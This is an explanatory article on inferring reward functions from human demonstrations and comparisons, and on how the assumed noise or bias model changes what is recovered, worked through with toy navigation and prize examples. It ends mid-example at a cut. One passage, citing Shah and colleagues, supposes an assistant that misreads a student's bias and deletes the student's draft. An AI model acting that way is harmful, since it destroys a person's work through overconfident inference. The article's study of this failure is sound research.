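# Learning rewards from noisy human feedback: how the assumed noise model shapes what is recovered

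## Inferring a reward from human behaviour

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system estimates what a person wants from what they do or say they prefer. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. The evidence is usually demonstrations, in which a person carries out the task, or comparisons, in which a person chooses between two ways of doing it. The person who supplies the behaviour is the *demonstrator*. Many experiments use a simulated demonstrator so that the experimenters know the true reward and can check the estimate against it.

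To infer a reward from behaviour, a system must assume something about how people turn what they want into what they do. This assumption is the *human model*. People take wrong turnings and misjudge how long things will take, and a system whose human model doesn't allow for such mistakes will attribute them to what the person wants.

For some tasks, nobody needs to learn a reward. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) give the example of chess, where a program can get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. They contrast this with scrambling an egg, for which no such formula exists. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that it is extremely hard to write down a reward for gripping an object safely or speaking politely that never encourages unwanted behaviour. A learned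 reward can also apply in situations that the demonstrator never met, where simply copying the demonstrator is a poor guide. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

That same portability makes errors dangerous, because the system will optimise the learned reward in situations the data did not contain. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. If a short cut to the goal then opens up, the system predicts that the person will ignore it and keep doing the boring work. The system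 was wrong about the reward from the start, but the error barely affected its predictions until the situation changed.

### A small navigation task

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment to maximise its expected reward (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). A toy example introduces the vocabulary. A walker stands at a junction and wants to get home. She can take a muddy lane, which gets her there in two steps through a gate, or a paved road, which takes three steps, past a shop and then a church.

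The places are *states* and the moves are *actions*. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes an action in a state. Here every move succeeds, but in many test problems a step may move the agent sideways. The *reward* is a number for each state and action. Suppose the walker loses 1 for every step except the one that brings her home, which earns her 10. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its full value and a reward two steps away for 81%. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from the junction to the front door. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

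By the lane, the walker's discounted total is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. By the road it is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. These totals are also the *Q-values* of her two actions at the junction. A Q-value is the expected future reward of taking a given action in a given state and then continuing by a stated rule, which in this case is to act as well as possible from there on. Under that rule Q-values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

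Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their transition probabilities T, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best next action. For the walker, we calculate backwards from home. Going on from the gate or from the church is worth 10. Going on from the shop is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so taking the road at the junction is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2.

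In a task where paths can loop, there is no last step to start from, so the standard method is to guess all the values, apply the equation to the guesses, and repeat. Rawat and Rust explain that this works because, with γ below 1, each round shrinks the remaining error and the guesses settle on a single solution. This repeated calculation is the *value computation*. A planning program performs it explicitly. People may not do anything like it, but most models of human behaviour treat them as if they did, and it matters a great deal where in the process a model puts the mistakes.

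### From behaviour back to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the reverse of planning, which derives behaviour from a reward. The learner is given the states, actions and transitions, observes the demonstrator's trajectories, and searches for the reward that explains them.

The learner tests candidate rewards one at a time. For each one, it runs the value computation and uses the human model to turn the resulting Q-values into a probability for each action. It then multiplies the probabilities of the actions the demonstrator took to get the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if that candidate were the true reward. Repeating the value computation for every candidate takes a lot of computing time in large problems, and much of the technical literature is about avoiding this.

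Suppose the learner considers only two rewards for the walker. In the first, she doesn't mind mud, and the numbers are as above. In the second, she does mind it, and stepping into the lane reduces her reward by a further 3, which lowers the lane's Q-value to 5, below the road's 6.2. The learner uses a crude human model in which people take the best action nine times out of ten. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the odds of an action rise exponentially with its Q-value. The walker then takes the road, which has a likelihood of 0.1 if she doesn't mind mud and 0.9 if she does.

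A learner that wants only the best fit stops there and concludes that she minds mud. A Bayesian learner starts from a *prior*, a probability for each reward before any data come in, and multiplies:

P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) × P(r)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of reward r given the data D. If the learner started out 80% sure that mud doesn't bother her, then after one walk by the road it is 69% sure that mud does. If the learner must act on a single reward, the average over the posterior is a reasonable choice. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) credits Ramachandran and Amir (2007) with showing that acting on this average minimises the expected loss from choosing the wrong policy. The guarantee assumes that the likelihood, and so the human model, is correct.

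Comparisons fit the same scheme. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made approximately in line with the reward. The set contains the two trajectories shown in a comparison or, implicitly, every trajectory the person could have produced in a demonstration. In both cases, the human model assigns a probability to the chosen option, and the rest of the inference is the same. The framework also covers switching a robot off, which is a choice of the trajectory where the robot stops over the one where it carries on.

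Demonstrations and comparisons give the learner different amounts of information. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world that contains a rug and a goal. They assume the human chooses perfectly, so each choice rules out every reward under which another option would have scored higher. Comparing a path over the rug with a path around it rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A single demonstration of the path around the rug also rules out rewards under which reaching the goal is bad, since the person could have gone elsewhere. In their experiments, it was more informative to ask for demonstrations early on and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

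But the extra information in the demonstration depends on an assumption about what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that this set of options is implicit and unobserved, so a learner that gets it wrong may infer a worse reward. If the walker has a pram with her and can't get it through the gate, she couldn't have taken the lane, so her taking the road is no evidence about whether she minds mud.

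### One detour, several rewards

Even if the lane is open to her, the learner's conclusion that she minds mud is only one reading of the walk. She may have meant to turn into the lane and missed it while looking at her phone. Or she may think that the farmer has locked the gate. In that case she expects the lane to cost her a step in, a step back and then the road anyway, which works out at about 3.1 against the road's 6.2. The road is then the right choice by her lights, with no dislike of mud anywhere in her reward. The trajectory is the same in each case, and no amount of staring at it will separate them. (Without some assumption about the demonstrator, behaviour alone doesn't fix the reward at all.)

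Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that distinguishes between such explanations. The agent walks through a small town with a noodle shop, a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut store. It ends up at the vegetarian cafe but takes a longer route than necessary, and the short route passes a donut store. The detour could be a random error or a plan to avoid the donuts. If the noodle shop is closed, the agent may also have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The learner computes a joint posterior over the agent's preferences, beliefs, noise and susceptibility to temptation. The walk is evidence of a strong liking for noodles if the agent probably believed the noodle shop was open, but carries no information about noodles if the agent knew it was closed.

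People reason much the same way. When Evans and colleagues told their subjects that the agent had accurate knowledge, and showed earlier trips that pointed to a preference for the vegetarian cafe, the subjects rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. Another 40 people saw the detour without that background, with the noodle shop closed, and wrote their own explanations, which tended to cite false beliefs and plain preferences instead. Observers interpreted the route differently depending on what they assumed about the agent's knowledge. The results show that inferences from the fuller human model are closer to people's than those from a model with random error alone. They don't show that either group was right, since the agent was fictional and had no true preferences to check against.

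The reward inferred from an agent's behaviour depends on the state of the world as well as the agent's beliefs. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) illustrates this with a task in which an agent starts within sight of a Chinese restaurant, walks through a second room with a Mexican restaurant to a third room with a Japanese one, then returns to the Chinese restaurant. The agent must be in a restaurant's room to see whether it is open. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the walk points to a strong preference for Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it is open, the same walk fits no strong preference.

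A learner that assumes people have full knowledge can mistake the effect of a false belief for a preference. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. The learner assumes the person knew it was closed, so it can't attribute the trip to wanting a drink and may conclude that the person likes going for walks.

### Noise and bias

A missed turning and a false belief also differ in a way that shows up with more data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student's mistake is an example of what psychologists call the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. It would be unreasonable to infer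 that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

*Noise* is random deviation from the best choice. If the student's forecasts were only noisy, some papers would come in early and others late, and over enough papers the pattern would centre on what the student was aiming for. *Bias* is systematic deviation that doesn't average out. A student with the planning fallacy keeps running late, so a learner that has watched fifty late papers is no better off than one that has watched five, and may be worse off because it is now confident. Shah and colleagues point out that a human model with noise alone can't correct for bias, because it gives no basis for preferring "underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier" over "overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later".

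The walker shows how the confidence builds up. Suppose she doesn't mind mud but thinks the gate is locked, and the learner watches her walk home on several afternoons. Under the crude human model, with independent slips one time in ten, the learner is 69% sure that she minds mud after one walk by the road, 95% sure after two and over 99% sure after three. Now give the learner a human model that allows an even chance that she believes the gate is locked and goes on believing it. The figures become 31%, 33% and 33%. More walks don't help, because both explanations predict the road every time, and at least the learner doesn't pretend otherwise. (She has no occasion to find out about the gate either, since she never goes near it.)

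Noise and bias are harder to separate than the example of the student suggests. A random error can occur afresh at each decision, or it can occur once and persist, as when someone memorises a wrong distance from a map. While it persists, it distorts that person's behaviour just as a bias would, and collecting more data from them doesn't remove it. Data from other people can average it out, because they have memorised different wrong distances, but it can't average out the planning fallacy, because they have that too.

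Bias can reverse the apparent order of someone's preferences. In another example, Evans and colleagues show the learner an agent who eats at the donut store on two trips and at the vegetarian cafe on one. A learner whose human model leaves out temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as noise. The learner that allows for temptation assigns a 59% probability to a preference for the cafe, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same trips agreed that the agent preferred it. Both figures are close to 50%, which seems reasonable with only three trips as evidence.

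Building a bias into the human model works if it is the right bias, but the wrong one can lead the learner to infer the wrong reward. Shah and colleagues consider a learner that attributes the student's missed deadline to a different, equally well-known bias, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The learner might then infer that the student enjoys the long nights of writing for their own sake, and an assistant trying to help might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that a robot with the wrong human model may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

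## Noise in the final choice

The easiest mistakes to handle in a human model are those made in the final choice. The demonstrator correctly works out what every option is worth but sometimes picks a worse one. For example, the walker who doesn't mind mud knows that the lane is worth 8 to her and the road only 6.2, but on some afternoons she takes the road anyway.

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its Q-value). The *rationality coefficient* β sets how strongly choices favor options with higher Q-values. At β = 0, the walker takes the road on half her walks. This falls to 14% at β = 1 and about 0.45% at β = 3, and it approaches zero as β goes to infinity.

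### Where the exponential comes from

The exponential follows from an assumption about the noise. Suppose that at the moment of choice each option b gets a score, U(b) = Q(b) + ε(b), where ε(b) is a random number independent of the others, and that the demonstrator takes the option with the highest score. Economists call this a *random utility model*. Suppose also that the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the right, for which

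P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−βx))

A larger β means less noise. For all the scores to fall below x, each option's noise must fall below x minus its Q-value. Multiplying these probabilities together gives exp(−S e^(−βx)), where S is the sum of exp(βQ(b)) over all the options. The slope of that expression is the probability density of the winning score:

β S e^(−βx) × exp(−S e^(−βx))

The density for the case where option a scores x and everything else scores less is the same expression with exp(βQ(a)) in place of the first S. Whatever the winning score turns out to be, then, the chance that it belongs to a is

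P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

which is the Boltzmann model. With only two options it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic function of the difference in value:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(a) − Q(b))))

Normal noise gives a different rule. If each option's noise is normal with standard deviation s, the difference between two noise terms is normal with standard deviation s√2, and so

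P(a over b) = Φ((Q(a) − Q(b)) / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the *probit* rule. It has no simple formula for three or more options, and Rawat and Rust describe the Gumbel assumption as restrictive but a dramatic saving in computation.

The probit rule is the older of the two. Thurstone proposed it in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) to explain why people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. Bradley and Terry (1952), in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*, gave each item a positive strength and made its chance of winning a comparison equal to its share of the pair's total strength. Setting the strength to exp(βQ) gives the logistic rule above. Luce (1959), in *Individual Choice Behavior*, extended the idea to any number of options using the axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on which others are available.

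For small mistakes, it hardly matters whether the learner assumes Gumbel or normal noise. If the normal noise has the same spread as Gumbel noise at β = 1, the walker takes the road on 16% of her walks with normal noise and 14% with Gumbel noise. The difference is much greater for large mistakes. Someone picks an option worth 8 less than the alternative about once in 3,000 choices with Gumbel noise and once in 190,000 with normal noise, so a single such mistake in the data is much stronger evidence against the true reward if the learner assumes normal noise. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) give the general form in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. With independent noise, the probability of choosing an option with value u over one with value u′ is F(u − u′), where F is the cumulative distribution of the difference in noise. They point out that exact recovery requires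 both the right family of noise and the right amount of it.

The derivation doesn't require ε to be a mistake. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, ε is part of what the person wants, perhaps a passing mood, which the person knows about and the analyst doesn't. On this account, the walker chooses correctly every time, even when she takes the road. Rawat and Rust also cite Matejka and McKay (2015), who derive the same formula from the cost of gathering information about the options. Which account is true matters to an assistant deciding whether to steer her back to the lane, but all of them fit her choices equally well.

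### Slips that ignore the cost

The crude human model from the first section, where people take the best action nine times out of ten, also puts the error in the final choice. But in that model, a mistake that wastes a day is as likely as one that wastes a minute. In the Boltzmann model, mistakes become exponentially less likely as the reward they lose increases.

Which noise model is more realistic depends on the kind of mistake. People choosing between two flats are more likely to pick the worse one when the two are almost equally good, but they probably press the wrong lift button about as often whatever is on the other floors.

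Suppose the demonstrator takes the worse of two options 10% of the time, however much worse it is, and the learner assumes the Boltzmann model. The learner will infer a difference in value of ln 9 / β, about 2.2 at β = 1, at every choice it observes. It identifies the better option each time but concludes that every mistake is equally serious. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model recovers a reward with the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who, like this one, takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The guarantee doesn't extend to the ranking of the other policies, which an assistant needs when the best policy is unavailable.

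Conversely, a learner that assumes a constant slip rate ignores information if the demonstrator's errors depend on how much reward they lose. In that case, the frequency of each error is evidence of the size of the difference in reward between the options.

### Action by action or route by route

A demonstration contains many choices, and the Boltzmann rule can apply to each of them or to the whole trajectory at once. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to each action. They assume that the demonstrator's policy doesn't change over time, which lets the learner multiply the probabilities of the steps. They also assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward throughout, which excludes someone who takes random actions at a fixed rate in order to explore. Their Q-values are those of perfect behaviour from the next step on. This is slightly odd,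 as Rawat and Rust note, because the demonstrator slips at every step while planning as if she will never slip again. (Other models put the later noise into the value computation itself.)

The demonstrators in Ramachandran and Amir's experiments were not Boltzmann choosers. One had learned the task by trial and error and stopped just short of the optimal policy, and the other looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. On random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, the inferred rewards were still much closer to the true rewards than those from an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell (2000). This is encouraging, but the demonstrators were nearly optimal, and the earlier algorithm does not account for demonstrators' errors.

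Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential to whole trajectories, so the probability of a route is proportional to exp(its total reward), with β absorbed into the scale of the reward. They derive this form from the principle of maximum entropy rather than from a theory of error. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the averages require, and the exponential form follows from that choice.

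They illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch and then divide, while route 3 is separate from the start. If the traveller chooses a whole route, each has a probability of one third. If she chooses at each junction, she takes route 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. These last percentages change on the way back, because the same roads branch in different places. Under the action-level model, the best route may also not be the most likely. If we make route 1 better by 0.4, then at β = 1 this model gives route 1 a probability of 36% and route 3 a probability of 40%.

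Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the trajectory-level model matched 78.8% of the distance the drivers covered, against 77.3% for the action-level model, a small but statistically significant improvement. Predicting the fastest route matched 72.4%. The trajectory-level model also gave the drivers' actual routes a higher probability, but they had fitted it over a limited set of reasonably good routes, which makes that comparison harder to interpret.

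The road network that Ziebart and colleagues studied had no random transitions, and the trajectory-level model goes wrong when there are some. Calculating the exact distribution is then intractable, so they use an approximation that multiplies exp(reward) for each trajectory by the probability of the random events along it. They state that this assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Under the approximation, the probability of an action is proportional to the average of exp(reward) over its possible outcomes, which one very good outcome can dominate.

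Suppose a person can take a sure prize worth 2 or a ticket with a 10% chance of a prize worth 5. The ticket is worth 0.5 on average. Its weight in the trajectory-level model is 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰ ≈ 15.7, against e² ≈ 7.4 for the sure prize, so the model predicts that she will take the ticket 68% of the time. The action-level model with β = 1 uses the average of 0.5 and predicts 18%. The trajectory-level model in effect lets her choose among outcomes, including the one where she wins. But as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, a human can't select a particular trajectory in advance when transitions are random.

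The inferred reward is then wrong too. If the person buys the ticket 18% of the time, the trajectory-level learner infers that she values the prize at about 2.0 instead of 5. She usually turns the ticket down because of the odds, but the learner infers that she would hardly care which prize she got.

Ziebart later replaced the model with *maximum causal entropy*, which counts the randomness in the demonstrator's choices but not the randomness of the world. The two versions are the same when every move succeeds. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that researchers had scaled these kinds of methods to learning from raw pixels, while Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had worked only on fairly simple tasks, such as small grids.

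### Near-duplicate options

Gérard Debreu raised a well-known counterexample to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Textbooks usually tell it with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Under the axiom, the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, and the two buses are equally good, so each of the three options gets one third. The axiom therefore predicts that the commuter will drive less often, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in color.

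The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent. A separate random draw for each bus gives bus travel two chances of a high score. But anything that makes the commuter prefer the bus on a given morning, such as rain, raises the scores of both buses together, so a sensible model would keep the probability of choosing the car at one half.

This matters a lot for trajectories, because almost every trajectory has near-duplicates. Suppose a learner lists ten equally good ways for a robot arm to pass a vase, nine on the left that differ by a centimetre or so and one on the right. Under the Boltzmann model, a person guiding the arm should go left 90% of the time. If the person goes left only half the time, the learner infers that the right side is better by ln 9 / β, entirely because of how it drew up its list.

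*LESS is More* (Bobu et al., 2020) proposes correcting the Boltzmann model by dividing each trajectory's exponential weight by the sum of its similarities to all the trajectories in the set, itself included. Nine near-copies then share roughly the weight of one, which solves the vase problem. In the paper's user study, the corrected model explained people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann model did. It also led to more accurate inference in toy problems with a known true reward. However, the learner needs a measure of similarity, which adds an assumption about how people see their options.

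Suppose that, of the three routes from A to B, routes 1 and 2 divide only to pass either side of a pond. We should then expect each of those two to be chosen about a quarter of the time, and predicting equal thirds would repeat the mistake in the bus example. If they are quite different roads that share only the first hundred metres, equal thirds seem better. The trajectory-level model ignores this overlap, while the action-level model's probabilities depend on where the routes branch, which is only a rough guide to how similar they are.

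### Independent errors and a single β

The models also assume that errors are independent over time. Suppose the walker passes three junctions on another route, each with a difference in value of 1.8 between the better and the worse turning. At β = 1, she takes the worse turning at all three with probability 0.14³, or about one in 350. But if she is on her phone one afternoon in seven, and on those afternoons takes the worse turning every time, the chance is one in seven. A learner that multiplies the three probabilities will treat an afternoon of distraction as strong evidence that she prefers the longer route. Rawat and Rust say that researchers assume independence mainly to keep the computation manageable. Methods that allow for correlated noise are still burdensome.

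A person also need not have the same β everywhere. The walker may be careful when crossing a main road and absent-minded in the lanes. The value of β has no meaning until the learner fixes the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work often sets β to 1 by default or uses one fixed value for every kind of feedback. They argue that this is unrealistic because steering a robot through a task can be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better.

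They also show that assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming too low a one. If a person makes a choice with a true reward 1 below the best option's, the model gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−β), which is 37% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. A learner that assumes β = 5 may therefore reject the true reward after one or two ordinary mistakes. If β is too low, the learner only needs more data to settle on a reward. In their grid-world simulations, assuming β = 1 led to significantly worse inference than a fitted β when the simulated human was very noisy, but hurt inference much less when the human was more reliable than assumed.

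### The near prize and the far prize

A small example shows how much the learner's conclusion depends on β, and which errors no choice of β can correct. A person can walk to a near prize worth 1 or to a far prize worth y, which is two steps farther away. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the far prize counts for 0.81y. She chooses the near prize 70% of the time, and the learner has to estimate y from her choices.

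Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value:

β(1 − 0.81y) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.847

y = (1 − 0.847 / β) / 0.81

The data determine only the product of β and the difference in value. A careless person (low β) facing a large difference can behave identically to a careful person (high β) facing a small one, so the learner has to assume β to recover the difference.

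| Assumed human model | Inferred y | Far prize after discounting by 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, β = 1 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Far-sighted, β = 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Far-sighted, β = 5 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| Short-sighted, β = 2 | 2.31 | 1.87 |

The form of the noise matters less here. Normal noise with the same spread as β = 2 gives y = 0.65 instead of 0.71. A constant slip rate is less informative. Someone who picks at random 60% of the time and otherwise takes the better prize also goes to the near one 70% of the time, but the learner can then infer only that y is below 1.23, the value at which the far prize would be worth the wait.

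The first three rows differ more than fivefold in y, but the near prize is the better goal in all of them. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, with unlimited data, assuming the wrong β does not change the ranking of policies in the environment that produced the data. It can still matter in a different environment. For example, if someone moves the far prize so that both are equally close, a robot that assumed β = 1 or 2 will fetch the prize worth 1, and a robot that assumed β = 5 will fetch the other.

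Now suppose the person is short-sighted and each step of delay halves a prize's value to her, so she values the far prize at only 0.25y when she chooses. With β = 2, the equation becomes 2(1 − 0.25y) = 0.847, and y is about 2.31. If her impatience is a failing she would not endorse, the right discount is still 0.81, which makes the far prize worth 1.87 and a much better goal.

No positive β gives that result under the far-sighted model. Rearranging the first equation gives 0.81y = 1 − 0.847 / β, which is below 1 for every positive β. She goes to the near prize more often than not, and if the only noise is in the final choice, the option she takes most often must be the one worth most to her. Skalse and Abate show more generally that, for the standard human models, a wrong discount factor removes the guarantee that the learned reward has even the right optimal policy, except in trivial environments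 where actions don't affect what happens next.

At β = 2, the far-sighted and short-sighted models both predict that she goes to the near prize exactly 70% of the time, so more of the same data wouldn't tell them apart, as with the locked gate. Moving the far prize one step closer would, because the far-sighted model then predicts 67% and the short-sighted model 42%.

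## Noise and bias in the value computation

The short-sighted person goes to the near prize because she undervalued the far one before choosing, so her mistake is in the value computation. Researchers mostly study such mistakes by simulating demonstrators that plan badly in a known way.

### Building a demonstrator that plans badly

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains why experiments on real people are difficult, though they would seem more convincing. Experimenters can't assign a bias to a volunteer, because people already have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered. Experimenters also don't know the volunteer's true reward. If they ask, the answer may be biased, and if they infer the reward from behaviour, they need the human model that they set out to test.

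An experimenter who simulates a demonstrator starts by writing down the true reward. For example, the walker who minds mud gets −4 for stepping into the lane, and her other rewards are as before. Her correct plan is to take the road, which is worth 6.2, compared with 5 for the lane.

The experimenter then alters the Bellman equation. If V(s) is the value of being in state s, the correct update is

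V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (r + γV(s′))

A planner starts with V = 0 everywhere and repeats the update until the values settle. Suppose the walker applies it only twice, so she looks two steps ahead. After the first round, the gate and the church are each worth 10 and the shop is worth −1. In the second round, the lane gets −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, which is correct. But the road gets −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, because home is three steps away by road and she hasn't looked that far.

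Next, the experimenter turns the Q-values into a policy. The walker takes the lane every time if she always picks the higher Q-value, and 99.9% of the time if she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. To produce a trajectory, a program starts her at the junction, then repeatedly draws an action from her policy and the next state from the true transition function, even if the demonstrator planned with a false one. The resulting trajectories take her through mud, although she dislikes it.

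Chan and colleagues did this in 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The reward consisted of three numbers, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate rewards. They recorded demonstrations of 3, 15 and 30 steps, ten from each starting state, and scored the learner by the probability it gave to the true reward.

### Eight altered updates

Chan and colleagues altered the update in eight ways, each with a parameter that sets how severe the defect is. The first replaces the maximum over actions with the *Boltzmann operator*, a weighted average of the Q-values:

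Σ Q(s, a) exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

This is the value the demonstrator can expect from a state if she chooses there by the Boltzmann model. It approaches the value of the best option as β grows, and at β = 0 it is the average value of all the options. It is the only one of the eight that represents noise. The other seven are deterministic, so a demonstrator with one of them makes the same miscalculation every time.

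Two of the biases distort the demonstrator's beliefs about chance. For the *illusion of control*, she replaces each transition probability by its nth power and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

Tₙ(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σ T(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

When n = 3, she believes that a move that succeeds 80% of the time has a 98.5% chance of success. As n grows, she comes closer to treating the most likely outcome as certain. As n approaches 0, she comes closer to treating every possible outcome as equally likely.

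With *optimism*, the distortion depends on what is at stake:

T_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ T(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω(r + γV(s′)))

The ticket described earlier has a 10% chance of a prize worth 5. At ω = 0.5, she puts her chance of winning at 58%, which makes the ticket worth 2.9 to her, more than the sure prize of 2. If the prize were worth 0.5, she would put the chance at 12%, close to the true 10%. A negative ω makes her pessimistic, so she underestimates her chance of winning.

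*Loss aversion* changes the reward itself. The demonstrator plans with f(r) in place of r, where

f(r) = log(1 + r) for gains, and f(r) = −c × log(1 + |r|) for losses

At c = 2, a loss hurts twice as much as a gain of the same size pleases. The logarithm also makes her less sensitive to the size of a reward. A single reward of 10 counts for 2.4, while ten separate rewards of 1 count for 6.9 before discounting. No value of c gives the correct planner, because the logarithm applies at every value.

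A person may also judge an experience by its best moment and ignore how long it lasted, which psychologists call *duration neglect*. Chan and colleagues represent this by replacing r + γV(s′) with

max{r, (1 − α)r + αV(s′)}

At α = 1, the demonstrator values a trajectory by its single highest reward. The walker would then be indifferent between the lane and the road, however long the road was, because the highest reward on both is for getting home. At α = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

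The remaining three biases concern delay. The simplest is a lower discount factor, but lowering it further doesn't always push behaviour further in the same direction. The walker who minds mud takes the road at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.55 she takes the lane, because the extra step by road now reduces her discounted return slightly more than the mud does. At γ = 0.3 she takes the road again, because home counts for so little that she mainly wants to avoid the mud in front of her.

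A *short horizon* limits the number of updates to h, as in the two-step example. Rewards within h steps keep their proper weight, and later rewards are ignored.

*Hyperbolic discounting* is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones. For this, Chan and colleagues use an update from Alexander and Brown:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′))

Suppose the only reward is a prize R at the end of a path. One step away, it is worth R, because nothing follows it. One step further back it is worth R / (1 + kR), then R / (1 + 2kR), and with n further steps R / (1 + nkR). This curve is hyperbolic, and k sets its steepness. At k = 0, there is no discounting.

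Alexander and Brown's update reproduces the hyperbolic curve but not the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting usually explains. Shah and colleagues describe people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but who sometimes take the $100 when the 30 days are up. Under the update, the inverse of the value of a prize R that is n days away is 1/R + nk. Each extra day adds k to the inverse however far away the prize is, so a demonstrator who initially prefers the $110 still prefers it when the $100 becomes available.

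The reversal occurs only if the demonstrator reapplies the hyperbolic curve from her current position at each step. Her plan then depends on whether she foresees the reversal. Shah and colleagues simulated both kinds of planner in a grid where a small reward lies near the path to a large one. The *naive* planner assumes that her preferences will stay the same, so she heads for the large reward, but she stops at the small one when she gets close to it. The *sophisticated* planner knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer and more dangerous path around the small reward.

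### Planning for one's own slips

The same question arises when the defect is noise, because the rule behind a Q-value can allow for the demonstrator's own mistakes or not. The *backup*, the step in the update that reduces the Q-values in a state to one value for the state, determines which. The maximum and the Boltzmann average are two possible backups. Another is the *log-sum-exp*:

(1/β) × ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

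At β = 1, they give these values for a state with two actions:

| Backup | Q-values 1 and 0 | Q-values 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann average | 0.731 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp | 1.313 | 0.693 |

A planner who uses the maximum assumes she will make no mistakes after the current step. One who uses the Boltzmann average expects to take the better action 73% of the time and get nothing otherwise. The log-sum-exp equals the Boltzmann average plus the entropy of the choice divided by β, so a planner who uses it assigns extra value to uncertain choices. Here it is 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313, which is higher than the value of the better action.

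A walk near a cliff illustrates the difference between the first two. A walker can get home in three steps along the edge or five steps inland. As before, each step subtracts 1 from the total reward except the last, which adds 10, and we ignore discounting. Without a fall, the edge path is worth 8 and the inland path 6. Each step along the edge carries a one in ten chance of falling, which subtracts 20 and ends the walk.

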